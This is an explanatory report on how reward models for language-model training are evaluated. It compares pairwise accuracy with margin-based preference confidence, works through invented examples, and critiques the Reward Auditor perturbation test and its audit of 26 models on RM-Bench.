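# Wrong preferences and weakly held preferences: what accuracy misses in reward model evaluation

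## How a reward model's judgement is scored

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models for best-of-N sampling, a simpler method in which the policy generates N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

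Errors in a reward model's scores can carry over to the policy trained on them, so researchers also test reward models separately. The usual measure is accuracy, which is how often the model ranks the better of two responses higher. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) object in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy doesn't show when a model ranks two responses correctly but with very little confidence. Assessing this objection requires defining "confidence", because researchers use the word for different quantities, and one can be high when another is low.

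### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator prefers the first.

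Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which runs from one response being far better to the other being far better, with no option for a tie. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so little of that detail reaches the reward model. Meta kept the strength of preference as an extra term in training for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. The typical label therefore records which response won but not by how much. Any strength in the model's judgement comes from the model and from patterns across many pairs, and can't be checked against a single label.

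The standard way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other one. The margin is

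$$m = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

and the probability that the model implies for the labelled preference is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Negative margins mirror these values, so −3 gives 0.05.

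A single score therefore means nothing on its own, because adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) cautions that reward scores are a learned preference signal and do not necessarily yield calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often the model is right. The formula converts any two scores into a number between 0 and 1, whether or not judgements at 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

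Training chooses the model's parameters to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a tie and 3.05 at a margin of −3. It never quite reaches zero, so widening a margin that already has the right sign still reduces it. This effect shrinks quickly because each pair's gradient is weighted by $1 - \sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a tie to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Roitman describes this as a built-in way of concentrating on hard examples, and places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. By the formula, however, the weight keeps rising as the margin becomes negative, reaching 0.95 at −3, so confident errors get the most weight.

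### What accuracy keeps and what it drops

Training, then, responds to the size of every margin. The standard test does not. In *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) arranged their data as trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The model scores the two responses separately. If the chosen response gets the higher score, the trio counts as a win, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. Over $n$ pairs,

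$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } m > 0}{n}$$

Random scores give 50% accuracy. Since $\sigma(m)$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $m$ is positive, accuracy is also the share of pairs where the implied probability of the labelled preference is above 0.5.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a margin shrinks from 3 to 0.01, the implied probability falls from 0.95 to just over 0.50, but the pair still counts as correct. If the margin then falls to −0.01, the pair counts as wrong, although the probability has moved by only half a percentage point.

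Ignoring the size of the margin has a practical advantage. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as working code against code with a bug, and they expect a good reward model to choose correctly on every such pair. On older test sets, taken from the data of earlier RLHF projects, accuracy has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. With a verified label, a choice can be marked right or wrong without deciding how large the margin should be.

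Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an open reward model, gets 94.3% on the RewardBench benchmark. The same model gets 42.1%, which is worse than guessing, on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which test resistance to irrelevant style and length. Harder pairs can therefore expose a weakness even when the test doesn't measure confidence.

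### Two quantities called confidence

Zang and colleagues define preference perception confidence, shortened here to preference confidence, as $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model implies for the response the annotator preferred. When the model ranks the wrong response higher, preference confidence is below 0.5, and it falls toward zero as the model's preference for that response gets stronger. A value of 0.05 means that the model gives the wrong response a probability of 0.95.

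Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use the word for something else. Their system asks a language model which of two responses is better, A or B, and takes the absolute gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$c(x) = \left| \log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B}) \right|$$

They describe the size of the margin, whatever its sign, as "how decisively the model favors its selected verdict". This report calls this decisiveness. It does not depend on the label, so a model that is nearly certain and wrong has high decisiveness but low preference confidence.

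Preference confidence requires a label, so it is suited to testing. Decisiveness can be computed for any two responses, including ones no annotator has seen. Zhu and colleagues use it to decide when the model should reconsider. If the gap is below a threshold, their system has the model write a short reflection and answer again. The default threshold is 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so the model may have to reconsider even a fairly firm verdict.

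Confusing decisiveness with a measure that depends on the preference label can make a result true by definition. Peng and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between confidence and accuracy for their reward model, and they measure confidence by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Taken literally, that gap is positive only when the model scores the chosen response higher, which is also the definition of a correct judgement. The correlation is informative only if confidence is measured without using the label, as decisiveness is.

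*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model's scores are, uses confidence in a further sense. Each response gets an interval of plausible scores, based for example on the spread among several scoring heads trained on the same data, and a judgement counts as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. The result therefore depends on the uncertainty in the scores as well as the margin between them. Scores of 3 and 0 fail the test if the uncertainty is 2 on either side, while scores of 0.2 and 0 pass if it is 0.05.

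### Reading confidence from different kinds of model

Zang and colleagues divide reward models into three families and calculate the margin differently for each. Models in the most common family output a score directly. Developers build them by taking a language model and adding a small layer that returns one number. The margin is the difference between the two responses' scores.

Another family comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the trained policy nevertheless contains an implicit reward. For a given response it is

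$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far training may move the one from the other. In words, a response earns a high reward if training has made it more likely than it used to be. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is very expensive to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, so both responses in a pair share it and it cancels in the subtraction:

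$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

Lambert and colleagues leave $\beta$ out when they score DPO models. This does not affect accuracy, because multiplying by a positive constant cannot change the sign of the reward difference, but it does affect preference confidence. If training has made the preferred response 20 times likelier and left the other's probability unchanged, the preference confidence is 0.95 with $\beta$ at 1 and 0.57 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The calculation also requires the starting model, which developers do not always release.

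The remaining family is generative judges, language models that read both responses and write a verdict. Here the margin is the log-probability of the verdict for the labelled response minus that of the other verdict. Applying the logistic function to the margin gives the labelled verdict's share of the two verdicts' combined probability. If the judge puts 0.7 on the labelled response and 0.2 on the other, with the rest on other words, the preference confidence is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probabilities depend on that reasoning and could differ in another run on the same pair.

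### Three models with the same accuracy

This invented example compares the definitions using three reward models, A, B and C, which score the same five preference pairs. Each cell for a pair gives the margin, with the preference confidence in brackets.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3 (0.953) | 0.2 (0.550) | 3 (0.953) |
| Pair 2 | 2.5 (0.924) | 0.1 (0.525) | 2.5 (0.924) |
| Pair 3 | 2 (0.881) | 0.3 (0.574) | 2 (0.881) |
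| Pair 4 | 1.5 (0.818) | 0.1 (0.525) | 1.5 (0.818) |
| Pair 5 | −0.2 (0.450) | −0.2 (0.450) | −3 (0.047) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean preference confidence | 0.805 | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| Mean decisiveness | 1.84 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| Mean loss | 0.251 | 0.648 | 0.701 |

All three models get the first four pairs right and the fifth wrong, so anyone who used them only to pick a winner from each pair would get the same five picks from each model. But B's confidence in its picks is close to 50% throughout, while C's is high on every pair, including the fifth.

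The measures below accuracy in the table rank the models differently. By mean preference confidence, A comes first, C second and B last. By decisiveness, C comes first, because its one bad error raises its score. By the training loss, C is the worst of the three, and slightly worse than a model that gives every response the same score, whose loss would be 0.693. Preference confidence and the loss rank B and C differently because they penalise errors differently. Preference confidence cannot fall below zero, which limits how much a single error can lower the mean. The loss has no upper limit, and C's error on the fifth pair accounts for most of its total. An evaluator who replaces accuracy with a measure of confidence therefore still has to choose how heavily to penalise a confident mistake.

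Averaging also loses information about individual pairs. A model with a margin of 0.97 on all five pairs would match C's mean preference confidence of 0.725, and its accuracy would be 100%.

Sorting the judgements avoids that problem. *RewardUQ* crosses right and wrong with confident and unconfident and reports the share of pairs in each of the four groups. The same sorting works with margins in place of score intervals. If a judgement counts as confident when the margin is larger than 1 in either direction, the five pairs fall out like this:

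| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Right, low confidence | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy is the sum of the top two rows. It counts A's four firm successes the same as B's four narrow ones, a difference that worries Zang and colleagues. In the bottom two rows, it also counts A's near miss the same as C's firm mistake. Preference confidence separates all four groups, falling from near 1 in the top row to near 0 in the bottom one. Decisiveness separates only firm judgements from weak ones, so identifying which firm judgements are wrong also requires the label.

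The cut-off of 1 is arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.15, two of B's four correct judgements would count as confident, and B's scores may just be on a smaller scale than A's.

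## The case for confidence: a correct ranking can be a weak one

Setting aside the question of scale for now, we can subtract 0.4 from every margin in the invented example, as if a small change to the text had lowered the score of each preferred response by that amount. Models A and C keep their four correct rankings and stay at 80% accuracy, because their smallest positive margin was 1.5. Model B's positive margins ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, so they all turn negative and its accuracy drops from 80% to 0%.

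Accuracy on the original five pairs gave no hint of this, but B's low mean preference confidence did.

Zang and colleagues argue that a reward model can pick the right response on every test pair and still have a serious defect, because it may "exhibit dangerously low confidence". Low confidence is dangerous because the conditions of use differ from the test set. Benchmark prompts are mostly tidy, but real users misspell words, paste in links and put odd spaces around their punctuation, and a policy in training may write the same answer as one plain sentence or as a page of bullet points. If each variation shifts the margin a little, a pair with a margin of 3 will keep its order under nearly all of them, while a pair with a margin of 0.1 will keep it only when the shift is tiny or in the right direction. An evaluator who records confidence can find the weak pair on clean data, before a variation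 reverses its order.

In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. A false one, identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition", got 4.47. The margin is 0.01 and the preference confidence is 0.5025, but the pair still counts as a success when accuracy is calculated. The third explanation adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false one. It got 4.66, so the extra clause reversed the ranking without making the explanation any truer. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

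The case for confidence rests on two claims, and one can hold without the other. The first is that a narrow win is a weakness in itself because it is more likely to reverse, which has to be tested by experiment. The second is that confidence reflects deterioration that accuracy misses, which can be shown mostly with arithmetic. If confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on every pair, an evaluator could easily measure the fall, even though no ranking would be close to reversing.

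### A deterioration that leaves most rankings alone

Accuracy registers a change only when a margin crosses zero. Suppose an evaluator scores 200 pairs, perturbs the prompts and scores the same pairs again. The margins fall by 0.3 on average, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2. Because both runs use the same pairs, the evaluator can work with each pair's own change, which removes the large differences between easy and hard pairs. The paired t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error:

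$$t = \frac{0.3}{1.2/\sqrt{200}} \approx 3.5$$

If the perturbation had no systematic effect, a value this far from zero would turn up about once in 2,000 tries.

Now suppose the evaluator has only the rankings. Most pairs are right both times or wrong both times, and these carry no information about the change. Say that 12 pairs turn from right to wrong and 6 turn from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by three points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the two counts:

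$$\chi^2 = \frac{(12-6)^2}{12+6} = 2.0$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The model, pairs and perturbation are the same as before, but this evaluator has no good grounds for reporting a problem.

More data would close the gap, but at these rates McNemar's test needs about 384 pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold, while the paired t-test needs about 62. Ignoring the size of the margins therefore means collecting about six times as much test data. This factor depends on how many margins lie near zero, which slightly weakens the case for confidence. When nearly all margins are close to zero, as in model B, even a small shift reverses many rankings and shows up in accuracy. Confidence has the greatest advantage for models like A, whose rankings are least likely to be reversed.

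Trained models have shown something close to the invented case. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses, with the labels swapped on a random share of the training pairs, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with untouched labels. With 10% of the training labels swapped, an 86-million-parameter model lost 0.9 points of accuracy, which few developers would notice. Its margins fell by 0.36 times the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair changes, compared with 0.25 in the invented case. McNemar's test found a significant difference in accuracy in only 64% of 25 combinations of clean and corrupted models.

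Accuracy moved so little partly because most of the changes in ranking cancelled out. About 11% of the test pairs changed order relative to the clean model. Combined with the small change in accuracy, this implies that roughly 6% of pairs turned wrong and 5% turned right. At the extreme, with half the labels swapped, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to effectively zero, and confident mistakes did not increase. This loss of confidence is the kind of defect that Zang and colleagues have in mind.

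Wu describes the damage as invisible to accuracy, which is a bit strong. With 20% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but McNemar's test, which uses only whether each ranking is right or wrong, rejected the hypothesis of equal accuracy every time. The rankings therefore contained evidence of the damage, given about 8,500 pairs and a pair-by-pair comparison. An evaluator who compares only the two accuracy figures would miss it.

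The fall in Wu's margins may also not all reflect lost ability, because a model trained on noisier labels should learn smaller margins. If one label in ten is wrong even on obvious pairs, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of 0.9, which is a margin of 2.2, however well it can tell the responses apart. Perturbing the test text avoids this problem because the same fixed model scores both the original and the perturbed text.

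With enough data, a sensitive test will also detect effects too small to matter. With 20,000 pairs, an average fall of 0.03, a tenth of the earlier one, again gives a t statistic of 3.5. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the size of an effect as well as its certainty. The usual measure of size for paired data is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It is 0.25 for the 200 pairs and 0.025 for the 20,000. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

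Cohen's d can be large even when the change in confidence is small, because it divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If a perturbation lowered confidence by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, d would be 2, but the drop would be too small to need fixing.

### How Reward Auditor works

Zang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test, which they call Reward Auditor. The property it tests is "suitability", their word for a reward model's reliability under one particular kind of perturbation. Write $q$ for the preference confidence on an original pair, $q'$ for the confidence on the perturbed version and $\tau$ for the largest drop that the evaluator will tolerate. The model is suitable for that perturbation if

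$$\mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[q'] \le \tau$$

So a model has no overall suitability. It may be suitable for prompts with typos and unsuitable for responses in Chinese.

The definition depends only on the drop in confidence. A useless reward model that gives every response the same score is therefore perfectly suitable, because its preference confidence is 0.5 both before and after the perturbation. Model B would also pass if a perturbation left its narrow wins narrow. The test can therefore miss the problem that motivated it, which was correct judgements made with low confidence. An evaluator concerned about narrow wins also has to look at the original confidences.

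The procedure starts with two runs of the same model, one on the original pairs and one on the perturbed pairs. For each pair the evaluator computes the difference $q_i - q_i'$, which is positive when confidence has fallen, and then the paired t statistic of these differences. (Working with confidence instead of raw margins has a side effect, since the logistic function flattens out at both ends and large margins can shrink a lot while confidence barely moves.)

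Zang and colleagues calculate p-values with a sign-flip permutation test instead of the t distribution, because the differences are often far from normally distributed. If the perturbation has no systematic effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are interchangeable within each pair, and swapping them only flips the sign of the difference. For example, suppose the five differences are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 (invented numbers). Their signs can combine in 32 ways, and the all-positive combination gives the largest t statistic. If the labels are interchangeable, the chance of seeing that combination is 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

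With hundreds of pairs there are far too many combinations to list, so the procedure flips the signs at random $B$ times and counts the number of rounds, $c$, in which t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, and it stops the p-value from being zero because the number of rounds was small. It also keeps the false alarm rate from exceeding the threshold. With 100 rounds and a 5% threshold, a test using $c/B$ would flag a harmless perturbation 5.9% of the time.

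The evaluator then computes Cohen's d and declares the model unsuitable if the p-value is below the threshold and d is above the tolerance. Zang and colleagues use the tolerance inconsistently, defining it as a drop in probability but comparing it with d in the decision rule. A tolerance of 0.1 means ten percentage points in the definition but a tenth of a standard deviation in the decision rule, which would be two percentage points if the changes had a standard deviation of 0.2.

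The last step deals with the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly robust model would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The standard remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. With ten tests, a single alarm needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, but if all ten p-values are at or below 0.05 then all ten count. Zang and colleagues adjust these thresholds by group:

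$$p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\,w_i}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of false alarms, $L$ is the number of tests, $k$ is the number of alarms and $w_i$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that perturbation $i$ does nothing. If changes to the responses seem to do harm in general, their weights fall and each of them needs less evidence.

### The audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models from all three families on RM-Bench, using five perturbations that alter the prompt and five that alter the responses. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant drop in confidence on the chat pairs under each perturbation, counted from the published results.

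| Perturbation | What changes | Models with a significant drop, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis formats | Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 |
| Punctuation habits | Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
| Irrelevant username | A random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Irrelevant weblink | A random link after the prompt | 13 |
| Character noise | Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
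| Length extension | Longer, more detailed responses | 4 |
| Structured presentation | Responses in Markdown format | 9 |
| Synonym transformation | Key words in the responses replaced by synonyms | 20 |
| Language conversion | Responses translated | 22 |
| Structured language conversion | Responses translated, expanded and formatted | 11 |

Zang and colleagues write that 80.7% of the models, or 21 of 26, "fail to maintain suitability across all perturbations", but this doesn't match their table. The table shows 22 models with at least one significant drop. If failing means having trouble with both prompt changes and response changes, the count is 15, because the other seven have trouble only with response changes. In their poster at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Zang, Wei and colleagues wrote "the majority" and gave no figure. The error is small and doesn't change the finding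 that most of these models lose confidence under some perturbation.

The audit marks results by p-value alone, regardless of effect size. If an evaluator also required a Cohen's d above 0.2, 94 of the 107 significant drops would remain, and all 22 models would still have at least one. Above 0.5, only 14 drops in nine models would remain, eight of them from translation.

Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to the responses do more harm than noise in the prompt. On the chat pairs this looks clear, with 66 significant drops out of a possible 130 on the response side and 41 on the prompt side. They suspect that reward models have overfitted to the wording and layout of responses that tend to win. But synonyms and plain translation account for 42 of the 66. The other three response changes produced significant drops in 31% of cases, almost exactly the rate for prompt changes. The excess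 comes entirely from two perturbations, and it doesn't appear in every part of the benchmark:

| Part of RM-Bench | Pairs | Prompt-side drops, of 130 | Response-side drops, of 130 | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 41 | 66 | 41% |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | 59 | 54 | 43% |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | 38 | 52 | 35% |
| Maths | 529 | 19 | 9 | 11% |
| Code | 228 | 9 | 7 | 6% |

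The evidence for a gap between subjects is much stronger. Confidence is several times as likely to fall in judgements about chat and safety as in those about maths and code. Sample size can't explain this gap, because maths has the most pairs and so the most sensitive tests. Zang and colleagues attribute it to the difference between objective tasks, which have a checkable answer, and subjective ones.

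That may be right, but there are simpler possible explanations. One is prompt length. Liu and colleagues count an average of 13 tokens (word fragments) per prompt in safety, 31 in chat, 96 in maths and 141 in code, so a random username makes up a far larger share of a safety prompt than of a coding prompt. Another is that confidence may have been low to begin with. RM-Bench is a hard benchmark, and Liu and colleagues found that a leading open model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged only 70.1% on it. Where a model is close to guessing, its mean confidence is already near 0.5 and has little room to fall, which is also why the useless constant scorer is perfectly suitable. An evaluator could check for this by reporting the original confidence beside every drop.

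The size of the effect also depends on the test data. Length extension caused a significant drop in confidence in four of the 26 models on RM-Bench's chat pairs, but in 20 on the chat pairs from the older RewardBench. Liu and colleagues had objected that earlier benchmarks often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can pick the better response by recognising the stronger model's style. In RM-Bench the same model writes both. Rewriting both RewardBench responses at length may remove the difference in style, along with any confidence that rested on it. If this guess is correct, it supports Zang and colleagues, because the drop in confidence revealed that the models were getting the clean pairs right partly for a bad reason.

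Accuracy would have revealed very little of the drop in confidence that translation caused. In 18 of the 22 models whose confidence dropped significantly, accuracy on the chat pairs changed by no more than three pairs out of 129. The clearest case is Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. Its confidence fell by 0.74 standard deviations, the largest drop that translation caused in chat, but its accuracy did not change.

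The divergence goes the other way as well. Extra spaces in the prompt changed the chat accuracy of another model, Eurus-RM-7b, by about 26 percentage points, or 33 pairs, while the effect on its mean confidence was practically zero. This can happen if many pairs cross the line by a small amount and a few others move a long way in the opposite direction. Across all ten perturbations and five parts of the benchmark, the rank correlation between the suitability results and the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.67. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two measures capture different things. It probably is. But then confidence is not simply a finer version of accuracy, and an evaluator who dropped accuracy would have missed what happened to Eurus-RM-7b. (They also report that suitability is the better predictor of how trained policies perform under perturbation, which is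 a separate claim with its own evidence.)

### What the test leaves out

Reward Auditor tests only for drops in confidence, so it does not flag a perturbation that raises confidence in the preferred response, however large the rise. On the chat pairs, for example, translation significantly lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (d = 0.55). Rewriting the responses in Markdown raised the model's confidence with nearly as large an effect (d = 0.49), but this was not flagged. On the harmful prompts in the safety set, Markdown raised the confidence of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 with a d of 1.89, larger than for any drop in the RM-Bench audit.

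Zang and colleagues defend the one-sided test on the grounds that the audit is a search for vulnerabilities, and an unexpected improvement creates no risk that anyone needs to mitigate. This is reasonable if the aim is to list the conditions in which a model gets worse, but less convincing if the aim is to find judgements that depend on things that should not matter. A model whose confidence rises by almost two standard deviations when the layout changes is responding strongly to layout, and the next layout change might not help. A two-sided test would be better for finding such judgements, but it would still miss a perturbation that raised confidence on half the pairs and lowered it equally on the rest, because the average change would be zero.

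The absence of a significant drop doesn't necessarily show that a model is robust, either. Four models had no significant drops in the chat audit. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, lost some confidence under all ten perturbations, with values of d from 0.03 to 0.19. On 129 pairs, a d of about 0.15 would be significant in a single one-sided test at the 5% level, and four of the ten drops exceed that. The correction for ten tests can explain why none of them was significant. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, has a significant result for synonyms at a d of only 0.11, where a single test would give a p-value of about 0.11. The group weights might explain this by making the test less strict, but Zang and colleagues do not report them.

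### Whether the right preference survives the perturbation

The whole audit depends on the assumption that a perturbation leaves the right preference unchanged. If the better response is no longer better, or is better by less, a good reward model should lose confidence. The assumption is safe enough for a username added to the end of a prompt, but much less safe for synonyms and translation, the two perturbations that produced the most significant drops in chat.

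A rewrite that swaps key words for near-equivalents may change the one word that makes a response wrong. To make the worse response in each of the benchmark's chat pairs, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into a correct response, and human annotators then checked that the errors were there. The two responses can be nearly identical apart from the error, as when one uses "superposition" and the other "entanglement".

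Zang and colleagues give an example in which this seems to have happened. The original text describes flæskesteg as a traditional Danish "roast beef dish" made from pork belly. The synonym transformation changes this to a classic Danish dish of roasted pork belly, which removes the error. If the original was the worse response in its pair (the error reads as if it was inserted), the reward model is now comparing two correct answers. Its confidence should then fall towards 0.5, and the audit would record that fall as a vulnerability.

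Their example of length extension goes wrong in the opposite direction. The original response correctly concludes that if the first of a month is a Monday, the twenty-third is a Tuesday. The longer version divides 23 by 7 instead of 22, gets a remainder of 2 and concludes that it is a Wednesday. If the original was the preferred response, lengthening it has made it wrong, and its label may now be wrong too.

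Translation is harder to judge. The example turns an English answer into Chinese. A faithful translation doesn't change whether an answer is true, so the order should stay the same, but the strength of the preference might change. Someone who asked in English and can't read Chinese has little use for either answer and might barely prefer one to the other. Even for a bilingual user, the translator's choice of terms can make a one-word error harder or easier to notice. Still, a reward model that scores responses in several languages should be able to distinguish true statements from false ones in each of them, and a large drop in confidence after translation could well mean that it can't. The published effect sizes are compatible with either explanation.

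Human annotators could settle much of this by relabelling a sample of the perturbed pairs, without seeing the originals, and recording how strongly they prefer the better response. The evaluator could then rerun the test on the pairs where neither the label nor the strength had changed. Zang and colleagues don't describe such a check. Until someone does one, the 42 significant drops from synonyms and translation in chat are an upper limit on how many reflect a real weakness in the models.

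## The case for accuracy: only the order of responses matters

Multiplying all of model B's scores by 15 would raise its mean preference confidence from 0.525 to 0.725, level with model C's, without changing its choice on any of the five pairs. The added confidence makes no difference to a developer who uses the reward model only to make such choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, that a reward model has to put responses in the right order, but the probabilities implied by its scores need not be accurate.

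Defenders of accuracy compare reward models to ordinary neural network classifiers, which are often overconfident. People use these classifiers anyway because they usually pick the right category.

### Order consistency

Write $r$ for the true reward, which nobody observes directly, and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score. The model is order consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards,

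$$\big(\hat r(x_1, y_1) - \hat r(x_2, y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of responses, the model's scores are an increasing transformation of the true rewards. Such a transformation can widen or narrow the gaps between responses, but it preserves their order.

In practice the evaluator has only an annotator's labels, and Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in true reward. They try to maximise accuracy, the probability that the model's order agrees with the annotator's. They prove that a model that agrees with the labels very often must also agree well with the true order, but the guarantee is loose. By their formula, 99% agreement with the labels guarantees the true order on at most 60% of pairs, and less if annotators are unreliable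 on some of them. Real models may do much better than this. But the guarantee applies only when agreement with the labels is very high, which no model could achieve on the older human preference data, where accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%.

If only order matters, training doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues propose splitting up the pairs, labeling each response "won" if the annotator preferred it and "lost" otherwise, and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and response. The classifier's log-odds of "won" serve as the reward. This works because a better response wins more often against typical responses, so it should get higher log-odds.

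But the difference between two such scores no longer has its Bradley-Terry meaning. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 2 and 0, and each meets opponents that are equally likely to have either reward. The first wins 69% of the time and the second 31%, so their log-odds differ by 1.6 instead of 2. Applying the logistic function to this difference gives a preference confidence of 0.83, while the true probability is 0.88.

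Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, which let them vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Each reward model they trained picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored that response. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley-Terry models did better when that share was below 10%. A developer can evidently give up the Bradley-Terry probabilities and still get a good reward model, at least for best-of-N.

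### Best-of-N depends only on the order

In this invented example, a policy generates four responses, and the first column shows the reward model's scores for them. The other columns show the same scores after each of three increasing transformations.

| | Original score | Divided by 100 | Cubed | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 8.00 | 7.39 |
| Response 2 | 1.2 | 0.012 | 1.73 | 3.32 |
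| Response 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.35 |
| Response 4 | −1.0 | −0.010 | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| Best-of-4 pick | Response 1 | Response 1 | Response 1 | Response 1 |
| Implied probability that 1 beats 2 | 0.690 | 0.502 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

The implied probability ranges from a coin toss to near certainty, but the user sees the same response every time.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses to a prompt correctly, then best-of-N with that model achieves the highest expected true reward possible with any reward model, for any policy and any N. This is because the highest-scoring candidate under a perfect ranking also has the highest true reward, and no selection method can do better than the best of the N candidates. The true reward function would therefore do no better than a perfectly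 accurate model with tiny margins.

Margins also depend on how developers collect their training data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training pairs in which the preferred response is the best of N samples. In the simplest case, where the rejected response is a separate random sample, the reward that training aims for preserves the true ranking. But its margins grow with N. When the policy has many possible responses, each with a small probability, the margin between two of them is

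$$m = (N-1)\log\frac{F_w}{F_l}$$

where $F_w$ and $F_l$ are the shares of the policy's samples that each response beats. If the better response beats 90% of samples and the worse one 60%, the preference confidence is 0.60 with N at 2 and 0.84 with N at 5. The responses are no further apart in quality in the second case.

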